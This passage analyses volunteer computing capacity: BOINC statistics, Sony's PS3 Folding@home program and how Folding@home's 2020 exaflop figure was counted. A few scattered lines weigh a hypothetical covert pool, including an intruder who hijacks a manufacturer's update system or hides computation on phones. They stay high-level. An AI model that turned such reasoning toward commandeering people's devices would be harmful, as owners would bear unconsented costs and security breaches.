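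Anderson doesn't state whether the 93 petaflops include Folding@home, but other counts from the period suggest that they do. *Personal Volunteer Computing* (2018) gives BOINC 22.6 petaflops from 858,000 active computers. *Mechanics* (Dalakishvili and Mikatadze, 2019), a white paper for a start-up that wanted to fund charities with donated computing, gives BOINC 27 petaflops on 2 December 2018 and Folding@home 135. It is a weak source. It credits one BOINC project, World Community Grid, with 792,885 teraflops, nearly 30 times its total for all of BOINC, probably because it confuses teraflops with gigaflops. But its BOINC total fits the count from earlier in 2018, and Anderson puts several of the large BOINC projects at about 1 petaflop each.

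| Date | Pool | Computers | Petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 (Anderson (2011), in a talk) | BOINC | 800,000 | 14 |
| 2018 (*Personal Volunteer Computing*) | BOINC | 858,000 | 22.6 |
| December 2018 (Dalakishvili and Mikatadze) | BOINC | not given | 27 |
| Around the end of 2018 (Dalakishvili and Mikatadze) | Folding@home | not given | 135 |
| December 2018 (Anderson) | "VC projects" | 700,000 | 93 |

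Anderson's total of 93 petaflops is best read as the output of volunteer computing as a whole, with BOINC supplying less than a third of it. BOINC's 27 petaflops and Folding@home's 135 add up to 162, which is too high. But if the 135 were x86-equivalent, the native figure would be about half, or 67 petaflops, going by the ratio between native and x86-equivalent counts in 2020. Adding BOINC's 27 gives 94, almost exactly Anderson's total. This is an inference from a close match, and the device count fits less well, because 700,000 is lower than the number of computers that BOINC alone had earlier that year. The two device counts may have used different windows for an active device, or Anderson's computing total may cover more projects than his device total.

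### The cost compared with cloud rental

A typical BOINC project costs its scientists about $100,000 a year for a few servers and a part-time administrator. Anderson compared this with renting a petaflop from Amazon's cloud service. A petaflop would take 20,000 rented machines at 50 gigaflops each. At $0.24 an hour per machine, they would cost $42 million a year, or 420 times as much.

The ratio depends heavily on which rented machine is used for the comparison. In his 2011 talk, Anderson used a small one that cost $0.09 an hour and delivered about 2 gigaflops, which puts a petaflop at $394 million a year. The 2018 comparison took its prices and speeds from a study published in 2010, and those machines lacked graphics cards like the ones that did most of the volunteers' computing. By 2018, cloud companies also rented out graphics processors, and a comparison with those would have given a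 much smaller ratio.

The comparison also leaves out what volunteers pay. The census implies that the average volunteer computer supplies 133 gigaflops, so a petaflop takes about 7,500 of them. If each draws an extra 100 watts for 60% of the year, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the owners would together pay about $600,000 more a year for electricity, six times what the scientists spend. If BOINC's 27 petaflops were spread over the same 700,000 devices, the owners would pay about $2 million per petaflop. Volunteer computing was still cheap, but people outside the project paid most of its running cost, as they would in a covert pool.

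### From 6,000 exaflops to 93 petaflops

Anderson's estimate of what volunteers could supply starts with 2 billion desktop and laptop computers. He gives current models a peak of more than 3 teraflops each, including the graphics card, for a total of 6,000 exaflops. He cites studies suggesting that 5% to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, and that desktop computers are available about 60% of the time. Multiplying the total by these two rates gives 180 to 360 exaflops, and Anderson describes the near-term potential as "on the order of hundreds of ExaFLOPS". He expected mobile devices to reach a similar capacity soon.

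The volunteers' 93 petaflops were about 1,900 to 3,900 times less than that. The shortfall has two parts.

| | Estimate | Observed in 2018 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers taking part | 100–200 million | 700,000 | 140–290 times |
| Average supplied by each | 1.8 teraflops | 0.13 teraflops | 14 times |
| Total | 180–360 exaflops | 93 petaflops | 1,900–3,900 times |

The fourteenfold gap per computer arises partly because the estimate uses peak speed, while the census measures work delivered. The estimate also assumes that all 2 billion computers are as fast as a new one. That count came from a 2014 web page, and many of those machines would have been old by 2018 or had only basic graphics. Availability is unlikely to be the cause, since the estimate's figure of 60% matches the 2006 measurements.

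Most of the shortfall is in the number of computers. The calculation applies the 5% to 10% rate to every computer in the world, but that rate is for people who learn about volunteer computing. Anderson puts the number of volunteers in 2018 at around 200,000. At that rate, only 2 to 4 million people would need to have heard of volunteer computing to produce that many volunteers. The true number must be higher, since many volunteers had joined and left, but it was clearly a small fraction of the world's computer owners.

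An intruder could avoid this part of the problem, but the fourteenfold gap would remain and might widen if the intruder had to keep the fans quiet.

### Why so few people joined

Anderson's earlier forecasts had also relied on participation rising. In 2006 he and Fedak estimated that about a million of the world's billion personal computers, or 0.1%, took part in some volunteer project. They thought that better publicity and a wider range of projects could raise this share by a factor of 10 to 100. Instead it fell to 0.035% in 2018, or 700,000 of 2 billion devices. Anderson's talk abstract *Exa-Scale Volunteer Computing* called volunteers a "plausible near-term path" to an exaflop. Volunteers did reach an exaflop in 2020, by one way of counting, but it took a pandemic, and they did it through Folding@home.

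By 2018 Anderson had an explanation for the decline. BOINC's design assumed that scientists would keep creating projects and that volunteers would move between them, as in a market. But creating a project took a large investment with no guarantee of volunteers, because existing volunteers tended to stay with the projects they knew. Each project also had its own name and website, which made volunteer computing as a whole hard to advertise. The set of projects hardly changed, and the number of volunteers slowly fell.

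Publicity mattered. In the 2006 data, jumps in the number of new computers coincided with publicity events, as SETI@home's first surge had. But publicity raises only the arrival rate, and because computers stayed for months on average, a burst of arrivals soon fades unless the coverage continues. Surveys that Anderson cites found that most volunteers were middle-aged men who worked in information technology, so a rate of 5% to 10% might not have held among other people even if they had heard of BOINC. Versions of the client that Intel, HTC and Samsung promoted brought no significant long-term increase.

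Paying volunteers in cryptocurrency attracted a small group with a great deal of equipment but did little to widen participation. Gridcoin, which rewards BOINC work, had 3,019 active users in December 2018, and Dalakishvili and Mikatadze report that these users supplied more than a quarter of BOINC's computing power. On those figures, each supplied at least 2 teraflops on average, compared with about 0.1 for the rest of BOINC's roughly 175,000 volunteers. The coin had lost 97% of its peak price by then, and Dalakishvili and Mikatadze conclude that the remaining users cared more about the social and emotional rewards. But they may have already bought the hardware and hoped the price would recover.

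Anderson's remedy was Science United, a website where volunteers choose fields of research, such as cancer or astronomy, and have their computers assigned to suitable projects. A new project can receive a guaranteed amount of computing before its scientists spend any money. This removes much of their risk, but it divides the volunteers BOINC already has, and someone still has to persuade new ones to install the client.

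## Volunteer computing through device makers: the PlayStation 3 and phones

BOINC's volunteers had to hear of a project, find its website and install a client. In 2007 Sony removed most of those steps for owners of its PlayStation 3 (PS3) game console by delivering Folding@home to them itself. Within six months Folding@home became the first volunteer project to reach a petaflop, with the consoles supplying about 80% of it. In 2012 Sony withdrew the program, and all the consoles left the pool.

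### How the program reached the consoles

Folding@home's scientists set a goal of one petaflop in 2006. By Folding@home's account, they looked for cheap consumer electronics with streaming processors, chips that apply the same arithmetic to long runs of data. They chose graphics cards and the PS3's Cell processor. The graphics card client came out in October 2006 and the PS3 client in March 2007.

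Sony Computer Entertainment (2007) announced that its next system update would add a Folding@home icon to the Network menu on the PlayStation 3's main screen. According to Gamasutra's *In-Depth*, this update was firmware version 1.6 and went to all PS3 users. Owners joined by clicking the icon. The program could also start whenever the console was idle, but Sony left that setting off by default. In PlayStation Blog's *Folding@home Update*, Sony told owners that they did not have to run the program.

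The project sized its PS3 work units for people who used their consoles in the evening. Each unit took about eight hours, so a console left on for one night would still return a useful result, according to the Stanford team's question-and-answer page, reprinted in Gizmodo's *PS3 Folding@Home TFLOP Rating Demoted by 50%, PFLOPS Still Possible*. The console drew about 200 watts while it worked, so one night used 1.6 kilowatt-hours, which would cost the owner about 24 cents at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour.

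### Registered users and working consoles

Sony Computer Entertainment's announcements give the cumulative number of registered users. The total was more than 250,000 after the first month (*PLAYSTATION®3 Users Significantly Contribute to the Folding@home™ Program*, 2007), close to 600,000 when the project reached a petaflop (*Playstation®3 Helps Folding@home Become the First Distributed Computing Network*, 2007), and over a million by February 2008 (*One Million PlayStation®3 Users Particpate in Folding@Home Research Project*, 2008).

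| Date | Registered PS3 users | Speed of the consoles (teraflops) | Consoles' share of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April 2007 | over 250,000 | nearly 400 | over half |
| Mid-September 2007 | close to 600,000 | 804 | 80% |
| 23 September 2007 | not given | 1,020 | not given |
| February 2008 | over 1,000,000 | not given | 74% |
| October 2012 | over 15 million | not given | not given |

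When the consoles alone passed a petaflop, PlayStation Blog, citing Stanford's statistics page, reported 1,020 teraflops from 41,145 participants, about 7% of the number then registered. Stanford counted a console as active only if it had returned a work unit within the past two days, so a console that ran the program only at weekends would drop out of the count for part of each week. The Stanford team considered the active count accurate only to an order of magnitude.

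Sony's method still reached an unusually large share of owners. Just after the launch, Gizmodo put the number of PS3s in the world at 2 million, with about 30,000 of them, or 1.5%, running Folding@home. That is about 15 times the share of personal computers that Anderson and Fedak had estimated for all volunteer projects a year earlier. The 250,000 who registered in the first month equal one in eight of those consoles, slightly above Anderson's 5% to 10% for people who learn about volunteer computing. However, early buyers may have been keener on technology than most people, and the 2 million figure comes from a gadget site.

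### The first petaflop

Folding@home passed one petaflop on 16 September 2007, according to both Sony and the project. Sony Computer Entertainment's *PLAYSTATION®3 Enables Folding@home™ to be Recognized by Guinness World Records™* (2007) gives 23 September as the day the PS3s did so on their own. ABC News' *Folding@Home Protein Project Hits a Petaflop*, citing the project's website, attributes 804 teraflops of the first milestone to PS3s, 163 to Windows computers and 43 to graphics processors. In his talk abstract, Anderson credits the first petaflop to 40,000 PS3s, which fits 23 September better than 16 September.

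The total depended on an assumed speed for each console, and the project had already changed that assumption once. Gizmodo reported that within days of the launch, when the published total was above 500 teraflops, staff cut their estimate of the PS3's speed by about half, although no consoles had left the project. The September figures equal 25 gigaflops per console, close to the 20 that the Stanford team had expected. The team was counting native FLOPS, whereas the project's 2020 exaflop was measured in x86-equivalent FLOPS.

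By Sony's figures, about 200,000 personal computers had supplied a quarter of a petaflop before the consoles joined, or 1.25 gigaflops each. That makes a PS3 20 times as fast as the average computer in the pool, yet Sony also said that 10,000 consoles could do the work of 100,000 computers, a ratio of ten. Part of the difference may be that ordinary computers were counted as active for longer than consoles, so their total included more machines that were no longer contributing.

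### Fifteen million users and 100 million hours

When the PS3 project ended, Sony and Folding@home both reported that more than 15 million users had taken part and given more than 100 million hours of computing. That averages less than seven hours per user, and a single work unit took eight, so many of the users must have tried the program once or hardly at all. By 2012 Folding@home was also part of a larger Sony application, Life with PlayStation, and the count may include people who opened that application for something else.

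The total of 100 million hours is hard to reconcile with the September 2007 record. Running nonstop, 41,145 consoles would have reached it in 101 days, but the program lasted more than five and a half years. Spread over that period, 100 million hours equals about 2,000 consoles running around the clock. Most of the consoles in the 2007 count may have run for only a few hours a day, and many owners probably lost interest later. Sony reported "more than" 100 million hours, so the true total could also be much larger. If 100 million hours is about right, the consoles performed roughly 9 × 10^21 operations at 25 gigaflops each, about 1.5% of SETI@home's estimated lifetime total.

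### One kind of machine, one source of updates

SETI@home had 86 versions of its programs for the different computers in its pool. Every PS3 had the same processor, graphics chip and memory, which Folding@home lists among the console's benefits. One version of the program ran on all of them, and a job that took eight hours on a console in the laboratory would take about eight hours in a volunteer's home. The team could therefore use an ordinary PS3 to set the credit for all PS3 work and impose a deadline, typically two days. Quick returns matter in this kind of simulation because many jobs start where an earlier one ended. With the consoles and graphics cards, the scientists went from looking at some results a couple of times a month to several times a day.

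Sony could also improve the whole pool at once by updating the software. Owners got version 1.1, which calculated faster, by restarting the program. In August, Sony Computer Entertainment America (2007) announced version 1.2, with new protein simulations and a screensaver mode that used slightly less power. Version 1.3 let owners play music while the console worked and could switch the console off at the end of a work unit. It ran only on firmware 2.10, according to a techPowerUp news post by the member Jimmy 2004, so owners who wanted it also had to install Sony's latest system software.

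Identical machines also share the same limits. The PS3 was fastest at simulations that replace the water around a protein with an average effect. It could also simulate individual water molecules, but its advantage over a personal computer was smaller. Stanford ranked it between graphics cards, which were faster but could run only a few kinds of job, and ordinary processors, which were slower but could run more kinds.

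A fault in the client could also affect every console. In notices collected with Folding@home's *PS3 server issues, update #4*, staff reported that the project's PS3 servers were overloaded. They investigated whether the consoles were failing to wait longer after each failed attempt to connect. Thousands of machines retrying at short intervals can keep an overloaded server from recovering.

SETI@home's volunteers replaced old machines and added graphics cards, but the PS3's processor was no faster in 2012 than in 2007. By 2012, the console ranked well behind graphics cards from ATI and NVIDIA, according to Gruener's *Folding@Home Removed from PS3 with 4.30 Update*.

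### Firmware 4.30

In October 2012, PlayStation Blog's *PS3 System Software Update (v4.30)* (2012) announced that Sony would stop offering Life with PlayStation to new users with the update of 23 October and close its services by the beginning of November. The update shut out new Folding@home volunteers, and the work of those who remained ended when Folding@home retired the PS3 client on 6 November.

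Neither Sony nor Folding@home gave much of a reason for retiring the PlayStation 3 client. Sony wrote that it decided to retire the program as a result of discussions with Stanford, while Folding@home wrote that it retired the client after discussions with Sony. Folding@home (2012) announced this on 22 October under Vijay Pande's name, in a post whose title said the team would continue "to push the envelope". In the forum thread *Why was the PS3 client discontinued?*, one volunteer could find no reason from either party, and another pointed to the console's ageing hardware. That explanation is plausible, since a separate client took effort to maintain and its share of the computing could only shrink as other machines improved. A reader's comment under Gruener's article quotes Pande as hoping for a PlayStation 4 version, but none followed.

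Owners who wanted to continue had no other way to get the program, because Sony decided which programs could run on the PS3. BOINC lets volunteers compile a project's program themselves if the project publishes its source code, even for a type of computer that the project does not support. Several readers who commented on Gruener's article listed the loss of Folding@home alongside that of the option to install Linux, which Sony had removed from the console earlier.

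### Phones: branded clients and Apple's rule

Other manufacturers promoted BOINC under their own brands. Intel offered Progress Thru Processors for personal computers, which it publicised through Facebook, and in 2014 HTC and Samsung released Power to Give and Power Sleep for Android phones. By Anderson's account, none of the three significantly increased volunteer numbers in the long term. The PS3 may have done better because the program was already in a menu its owners used, while phone owners had to hear of an app and install it. However, the hours recorded on the PS3 suggest that many of its volunteers did not stay either.

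Phones can also compute for less of the day than consoles. BOINC computes on a mobile device only when it is plugged in and fully charged, and communicates only over Wi-Fi. If a phone spends eight hours a night on its charger and takes two hours to fill its battery, it can compute for six hours, or a quarter of the day. Anderson's estimate for the world's 10 billion mobile devices assumed 40%.

Apple's App Store rules keep BOINC off the iPhone. They forbid an app to download code that changes what it does, and the BOINC client has to download such code for every project it runs. Android is therefore the only mobile system on Anderson's list of platforms for the client. In principle, a project could build one fixed calculation into its own iPhone app, but Apple would have to approve the app and every later version. An operator who wanted to hide a calculation on iPhones would have to get past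 the same review or break the phone's security.

### What control of the update channel is worth

Sony kept the pool much smaller by leaving automatic running off. At 25 gigaflops each, 2 million consoles had a combined speed of 50 petaflops. If Sony had switched the program on for everyone, and a fifth of the consoles had been on and connected at any moment, they would have supplied 10 petaflops, ten times the volunteers' record. But those 400,000 consoles, each finishing a unit every eight hours, would have returned about 14 units a second to servers that had trouble with far fewer. The owners would also have noticed, because a console that draws 200 watts all night is warm and its fan is audible.

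Sony asked PlayStation 3 owners for permission, but some other vendors have shipped software that computed without it. An intruder who took over a manufacturer's update system could install such software on every device the system serves, without breaking into them one by one. The intruder would have to defeat the manufacturer's safeguards, such as the secret key that signs each update. Once the manufacturer discovered the intrusion and regained control, it could send a repair through the same system. A botnet of mixed computers is slower to assemble, but no single company can update all of them, so its operator is less likely to lose every machine at once.

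## Folding@home in spring 2020: how the exaflop was counted

After Folding@home retired its PlayStation 3 client, the project ran on personal computers again, and most of its speed came from their graphics cards. The pool passed 10, 40 and then 100 petaflops before the pandemic, according to Folding@home's *Project Timeline*. In spring 2020 it grew more than tenfold within weeks. The project announced 1.5 exaflops on 25 March and 2.4 exaflops on 13 April. Zimmerman and colleagues later put the peak at 1.01 exaflops. All three figures are x86-equivalent and differ mainly in which machines they include.

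### Growth from February to April

John Chodera's laboratory launched the first Folding@home simulations of the coronavirus's proteins in February, according to Voelz and colleagues. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and four days later the project called for help. In less than a week, 400,000 people signed up (Thubron 2020, *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined*). The project announced around 20 March that it had reached 470 petaflops, and on 25 March that it had passed an exaflop.

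| Date | Processors listed | Native petaflops | x86-equivalent petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | 110,685 | 47 | 99 |
| About 20 March | 386,529 | 474 | 958 |
| 25 March | 593,983 | 768 | 1,555 |
| 13 April | not given | about 1,190 | about 2,400 |

The figures for early March and 20 March come from a volunteer's copy of the project's statistics page in *F@H OS Stats*. Those for 25 March come from a listing in Shilov's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (2020). The April total comes from a tweet by the project, reproduced in Windows Central's *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). Its native equivalent is an estimate based on the 25 March ratio.

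The project announced 470 petaflops in native FLOPS and, a week later, 1.5 exaflops in x86-equivalent FLOPS. Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Network Breaks the ExaFLOP Barrier In Fight Against Coronavirus* (2020) compared the two figures and reported that performance had more than doubled, but the rise was 62% when measured in either unit alone. HotHardware's *Folding@home Flexes 470 PetaFLOPS Compute, Surpassing Top Supercomputers In COVID-19 Research Push* understates the growth by comparing 98.7 x86-equivalent petaflops at the beginning of March with 470 native petaflops, which makes a tenfold rise look fivefold. The project's own timeline still lists the 470 petaflops and 1.5 exaflops as successive steps. In native FLOPS, the project's total on 25 March was 768 petaflops, which is less than an exaflop.

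The starting point for measuring Folding@home's growth is uncertain. The volunteer who copied the figures noted that the statistics page had changed format overnight, and the average number of cores per processor rose from 3.0 to 7.7 between the two listings. Newcomers may have had newer computers, but the project may also have changed how it counted cores. Zimmerman and colleagues wrote that the project's computing power grew about a hundredfold, but the website's totals show a smaller increase, from 99 petaflops to 2,400, or about 24 times.

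### A million devices

Zimmerman and colleagues reported that Folding@home grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. Voelz and colleagues reported the same two numbers, but for users instead of devices, and wrote that the growth took a month. The difference between users and devices matters because one user may own several machines. The statistics page already listed 110,685 processors in early March, nearly four for each of the 30,000 reported devices or users.

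Unlike the 30,000, the million is a cumulative count of users, as the growth chart in Zimmerman and colleagues' paper shows. Like SETI@home's download count, it can only rise, so a volunteer who ran one work unit in March and then removed the program is still counted in the million in May.

Some early reports of a million computers may also have counted machines twice, once for the processor and once for the graphics card. The listing for 25 March has 593,983 processors and 435,563 graphics cards, which add up to 1.03 million. In an article from about that time, NVIDIA gave the number as more than a million computers in the text but "as many as 700,000 home PCs" in the summary. If most computers had one processor, about 600,000 had returned work by 25 March.

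### Volunteers, companies and data centres

Zimmerman and colleagues wrote that many people were drawn to the chance to act when they felt helpless. One volunteer quoted by NVIDIA said that having something to contribute had helped their mental state. In ordinary years, according to Voelz and colleagues, people join out of scientific curiosity or because they know someone with one of the diseases under study. Others are gamers and computing enthusiasts who enjoy competing for points. In 2020 the disease affected everyone, and many people were at home with their computers.

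Technology companies and the press also recruited volunteers. Shilov's article invited readers to join AnandTech's team, which was racing its sister site Tom's Hardware. NVIDIA and EVGA, which makes graphics cards, had teams too. Zimmerman and colleagues thanked Dell, HP, the retailer Best Buy and La Liga, Spain's football league, for spreading the word. Tom's Hardware reported that Rosetta@home, a BOINC project that also worked on the coronavirus, had only doubled its users since February. So the cause alone doesn't explain Folding@home's growth, and the headlines about beating supercomputers probably attracted more people.

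Some volunteers put up with the heat their computers produced. According to NVIDIA, a computer specialist in Britain told the project that folding had "on and off heated the top floor of my house". A reader of Tom's Hardware wrote that his processor reached more than 90°C even with the side of the case off and a large fan blowing in.

The pool also included machines that did not belong to households. NVIDIA offered a container, a program packaged with everything it needs to run, so that companies and supercomputing centres could run Folding@home on racks of servers. The project's statistics page did not list such machines separately, but its Linux figures give a rough indication, because most servers run Linux and few home computers do. Linux machines made up 11% of the total on 25 March. They averaged 10.4 cores per processor, compared with 7.6 for Windows and 5.5 for Macs, which is consistent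 with some of them being servers.

Linux is an imperfect sign that a machine came from outside a home, since some enthusiasts use it on computers they build for folding, and companies could also lend Windows machines. In *Statistics (not the usual...)*, a volunteer who described very large contributions that soon disappeared linked them to a peak in points on 20 March. Any such machines would still have been in the website's total five days later. Perhaps 10% of the pool's speed came from outside homes, and the share could be as low as 5% or as high as 20%, but consumer hardware supplied most of the speed in either case.

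### Rebuilding the 1.01 exaflops

Zimmerman and colleagues counted about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores over three days at the peak, then multiplied each number by an assumed speed.

| | Number | Native teraflops each | x86-equivalent teraflops each | Native petaflops | x86-equivalent petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards | 280,000 | 1.672 | 3.53 | 468 | 988 |
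| Processor cores | 4,800,000 | 0.0127 | 0.0127 | 61 | 61 |
| Total | | | | 529 | 1,049 |

The rounded counts give 1.05 exaflops, 4% above the published 1.01. Rounding explains only part of the gap, since 275,000 cards and 4.75 million cores would still give 1.03. The exact counts may have been lower than the paper's approximate ones, but the gap is too small to affect any comparison.

The same machines supply 0.53 exaflops in native FLOPS, so the pool passed an exaflop only in x86-equivalent FLOPS. The conversion raises only the graphics cards' contribution, because a processor core's speed is the same in both units.

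Graphics cards supplied 94% of the x86-equivalent total. Nearly five million processor cores, which almost any computer could have contributed, supplied only 61 petaflops. Tom's Hardware mistakenly credited the 1.5 exaflops to processors and described the graphics cards as an addition. On 25 March the pool had 73 graphics cards for every 100 processors. Many ordinary home computers have only the basic graphics built into the processor, so a pool of randomly chosen computers would probably have had fewer cards that could do this work.

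### Three days or 50

The website's totals came from devices that had returned a work unit in the previous 50 days. Shilov reproduced the full listing for the evening of 25 March.

| Operating system | Graphics cards | Processor cores | Native petaflops | x86-equivalent petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 390,775 | 3,588,315 | 680 | 1,385 |
| Linux | 44,788 | 811,997 | 85 | 167 |
| macOS | 0 | 230,198 | 3 | 3 |
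| Total | 435,563 | 4,630,510 | 768 | 1,555 |

Applying the paper's assumed speeds to the website's device counts gives 1.60 exaflops, within 3% of the website's total, so the speeds per device were almost the same in both estimates. The website's total was higher than the paper's because it included 435,563 graphics cards, 56% more than the paper's 280,000.

The website's Mac figures suggest that the project multiplied the number of processor cores by a fixed speed. Folding@home did not use graphics cards on Macs, so their total comes from processor cores alone, and dividing it by the number of cores gives a round 0.0112 teraflops each. A forum administrator gave a different explanation in *Statistics (not the usual...)*, writing that the project worked backwards from the operations needed to complete the returned work units. That method would have measured delivered work, so idle hours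 would have lowered the total. The website's listing fits a count of devices better, as does the method in Zimmerman and colleagues' paper.

A 50-day window was reasonable when the pool changed slowly, but on 25 March it reached back to 4 February, and on 13 April to 23 February. The April total therefore still included almost everyone who had joined during the surge, even people who had returned one unit and left. If processors supplied about 0.08 of the 2.4 exaflops, the rest represents roughly 650,000 to 700,000 graphics cards, more than twice as many as Zimmerman and colleagues found in their best three days.

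The paper's peak probably came after 25 March. The paper counted devices that had returned work in the past three days, and the website counted those that had done so in the past 50, so the paper's count for a given day cannot be larger. Yet the paper's peak was 4.8 million cores, while the website listed 4.63 million on 25 March. If both counted cores in the same way, the peak came later. The project may not yet have reached an exaflop by the paper's method on the day it celebrated doing so.

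### Whether 1.01 exaflops is too low or too high

Zimmerman and colleagues called their estimate conservative because they assumed that every graphics card was slower than the GTX 980, which was released before 2015. Their figure was 1.672 native teraflops per card, a third of the GTX 980's 5. They assumed 0.0127 teraflops per processor core, compared with 0.046 for a core in an Intel processor from 2013. If every card and core had matched those two models, the pool's peak would have been 3.2 x86-equivalent exaflops, or 1.6 native exaflops.

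The real average is unknown. Some volunteers had bought the newest cards for gaming, while others ran the program on old computers and laptops. The speeds came from the project's long-standing estimates for its statistics page, which did not necessarily keep up with newer hardware. The project had raised these estimates at least once, especially for graphics cards, because the old ones were "likely too conservative", according to Folding@home's *New server stats reporting page*.

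However, the GTX 980's 5 teraflops is a peak speed, and a simulation reaches only part of a card's peak. Suppose the average card was as fast as a GTX 980 and the program reached 40% of its peak, as in the hypothetical pool used earlier. Each card would then deliver 2 native teraflops while working, not far above the assumed 1.672. The low assumed speed may therefore do little more than allow for the program's inefficiency, leaving little margin for other errors.

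The largest of these is the time machines spent doing something else. A card that finished one unit on a Saturday afternoon counts the same as one that ran for all three days. The 2006 study of SETI@home's computers found them available about 60% of the time. At that rate, 280,000 cards that each delivered 2 teraflops while working would have averaged 0.34 exaflops native over the three days. Some cards were also waiting for jobs, because the project's scientists could not keep everyone supplied. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than Top 500 Supercomputers Combined* that the pool had a capacity of 2.4 exaflops but was not using all of it.

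Volunteers on the forum suggested estimating the real output more closely by querying the project's server for devices that had returned work in the past day. That would exclude most people who had left and most duplicates created by reinstalling the program, but it would miss slow computers that needed more than a day to finish one unit. It would still treat every device as if it had run all day.

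Plausible figures for the same pool therefore range from about 0.3 exaflops, the average native speed it may have delivered, to 3.2 exaflops, its x86-equivalent peak if its cards and processors matched strong models from 2013 and 2014. The published figure of 1.01 exaflops is a reasonable estimate of peak x86-equivalent capacity, but it overstates how fast the pool worked from day to day. The native figure of 0.53 exaflops is a better starting point for comparison with a covert pool, because it can be set against the native speed of the cards an intruder might reach. It should then be reduced for idle time.

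### Whether Folding@home was the first exascale computer

Zimmerman and colleagues described Folding@home as the first exascale computer, as does the project's timeline. They noted that the first exascale supercomputer was not due to start work until the end of 2021. Voelz and colleagues called the pool "orders of magnitude larger than the largest supercomputers", but later in the same article they put it at at least five times Summit's speed, and a factor of five is less than one order of magnitude.

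The result depends heavily on the count.

| Count | Exaflops | Multiple of Summit's 0.2-exaflop peak |
|---|---|---|
| x86-equivalent, 50 days, 13 April | 2.4 | 12 |
| x86-equivalent, 50 days, 25 March | 1.55 | 7.8 |
| x86-equivalent, three days, peak | 1.01 | 5 |
| Native, 50 days, 25 March | 0.77 | 3.8 |
| Native, three days, peak | 0.53 | 2.6 |
| Double precision, three days, peak | about 0.05 | about 0.2 |

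The last row is a rough estimate, based on the assumption that graphics cards run at one thirty-second of their single-precision speed in double precision, and processors at half. The US Department of Energy defines exascale in double precision, and by that definition the pool was about 20 times too slow.

Summit's 0.2 exaflops is a double-precision figure. The graphics processors that supply nearly all of its speed work about twice as fast in single precision, so its single-precision peak is about 0.4 exaflops. Folding@home's native three-day figure is only about 1.3 times that. If its cards and processors had matched the 2013 and 2014 models, the pool would have been about four times as fast as Summit. Folding@home was therefore probably somewhat faster than Summit at the kind of arithmetic its simulations needed, but by much less than the "10x" in the project's tweet of 25 March, which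 compared an x86-equivalent estimate with Summit's Linpack score.

Summit had already reached 3.3 exaflops in mixed precision, which weakens Folding@home's claim to be first. NVIDIA praised it more narrowly as the first crowd-sourced effort to reach exascale, which is accurate if x86-equivalent operations count. A conventional machine met the stricter definition about two years later. In July 2022 the particle accelerator simulation program WarpX ran across an entire US exascale system for the first time, according to *From Compact Plasma Particle Sources to Advanced Accelerators with Modeling at Exascale*.

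### Whether it was faster than the top 500 combined

As the pool grew, the comparisons included more supercomputers. Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than World's Top 7 Supercomputers, Combined* put the pool at 470 petaflops. On 25 March the same site compared it with the top 103, and in April the project claimed to be faster than all 500 in the usual world ranking. Between the first two comparisons, the unit changed from native to x86-equivalent FLOPS, which doubled the pool's apparent speed.

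The 500 machines on the November 2019 TOP500 list, which was still current in April 2020, had a combined Linpack score of about 1.65 exaflops. Folding@home's April figure of 2.4 exaflops is higher, but it is in x86-equivalent FLOPS and includes everyone who had returned work in the past 50 days. In native FLOPS, the April figure is about 1.2 exaflops, which is below the TOP500 total. The three-day peak reported by Zimmerman and colleagues is below the TOP500 total in either unit, and they claimed only that the pool was faster than the top 100 machines combined.

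Even that comparison is between an estimate of capacity and Linpack scores. In a tweet on 13 April, the project described the volunteers and Summit as complementary, with Summit running short calculations on thousands of graphics processors at once and the volunteers running longer calculations in smaller pieces.

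## What Folding@home did with the machines, and how the pool shrank

For several weeks in spring 2020, volunteers joined Folding@home faster than the project could give them work. The exaflop total counted every machine that had recently returned work, including idle ones, but the scientific output depended just as much on the project's servers and the people who prepared its simulations.

### Volunteers waiting for work

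NVIDIA urged gamers to join Folding@home on 13 March. In IPS News' *Folding@Home had settled into a low-profile niche. Then came COVID-19*, Greg Bowman, the Washington University professor who led the project, says that the servers easily handled three to five times the usual traffic, but at 20 times they could not write the returning results to disk fast enough. The project had only six servers at the university and its partner sites, and it stopped sending out work units while they caught up.

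In mid-March, a volunteer complained in the Folding@home forum thread *COVID-19* that a graphics card had been idle for two days. A site administrator replied that the project had brought old servers back into use and was handing out more than 50,000 units an hour, but that getting one was still a matter of luck. The statistics page listed 386,529 processors around 20 March. At 50,000 units an hour, each processor would have received one about every eight hours, with none left for graphics cards. Volunteers in another Folding@home thread, *out of work?????*, reported waits of 24 and 48 hours. The statistics page sometimes failed to load, and a reply in *F@H OS Stats* blamed people who checked their points too often.

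Accounts differ on whether the project was short of servers or of jobs. The administrator wrote in Folding@home's *Wuhan Corona Virus / COVID-19 / SARS-CoV-2* that the work had not run out and that the servers were handing out as much as they could. Bowman says the database also ran out of simulations. A volunteer who had been there from the start pointed out that researchers have limited time to create new units. Both shortages were probably real, since extra servers would not have helped once the prepared jobs were gone. Hackaday's *Behind the Scenes of Folding@Home* (2020) reported on 31 March that the servers had grown but not yet caught up, and that the project needed experts to prepare units and interpret the results.

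*FAH Stats*, from Folding@home, describes the results of one volunteer's week of logging the statistics page in late March. Graphics cards as a group were receiving roughly 12 jobs a second, and processors about the same. Multiplying that rate by the average job time gives the number of cards at work. If jobs averaged three hours, about 130,000 cards were busy at once, fewer than half of the 280,000 that Zimmerman and colleagues counted at the peak. Keeping all 280,000 busy would have required an average of six and a half hours. The rate is one person's rough reading, but it suggests that many of the cards in the exaflop total were waiting or switched off.

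Bowman told Communications of the ACM that volunteers with idle machines should not conclude the project didn't need them. This was reasonable because a larger pool still helped whenever the servers had spare work. But each new volunteer added less than the headline total implied.

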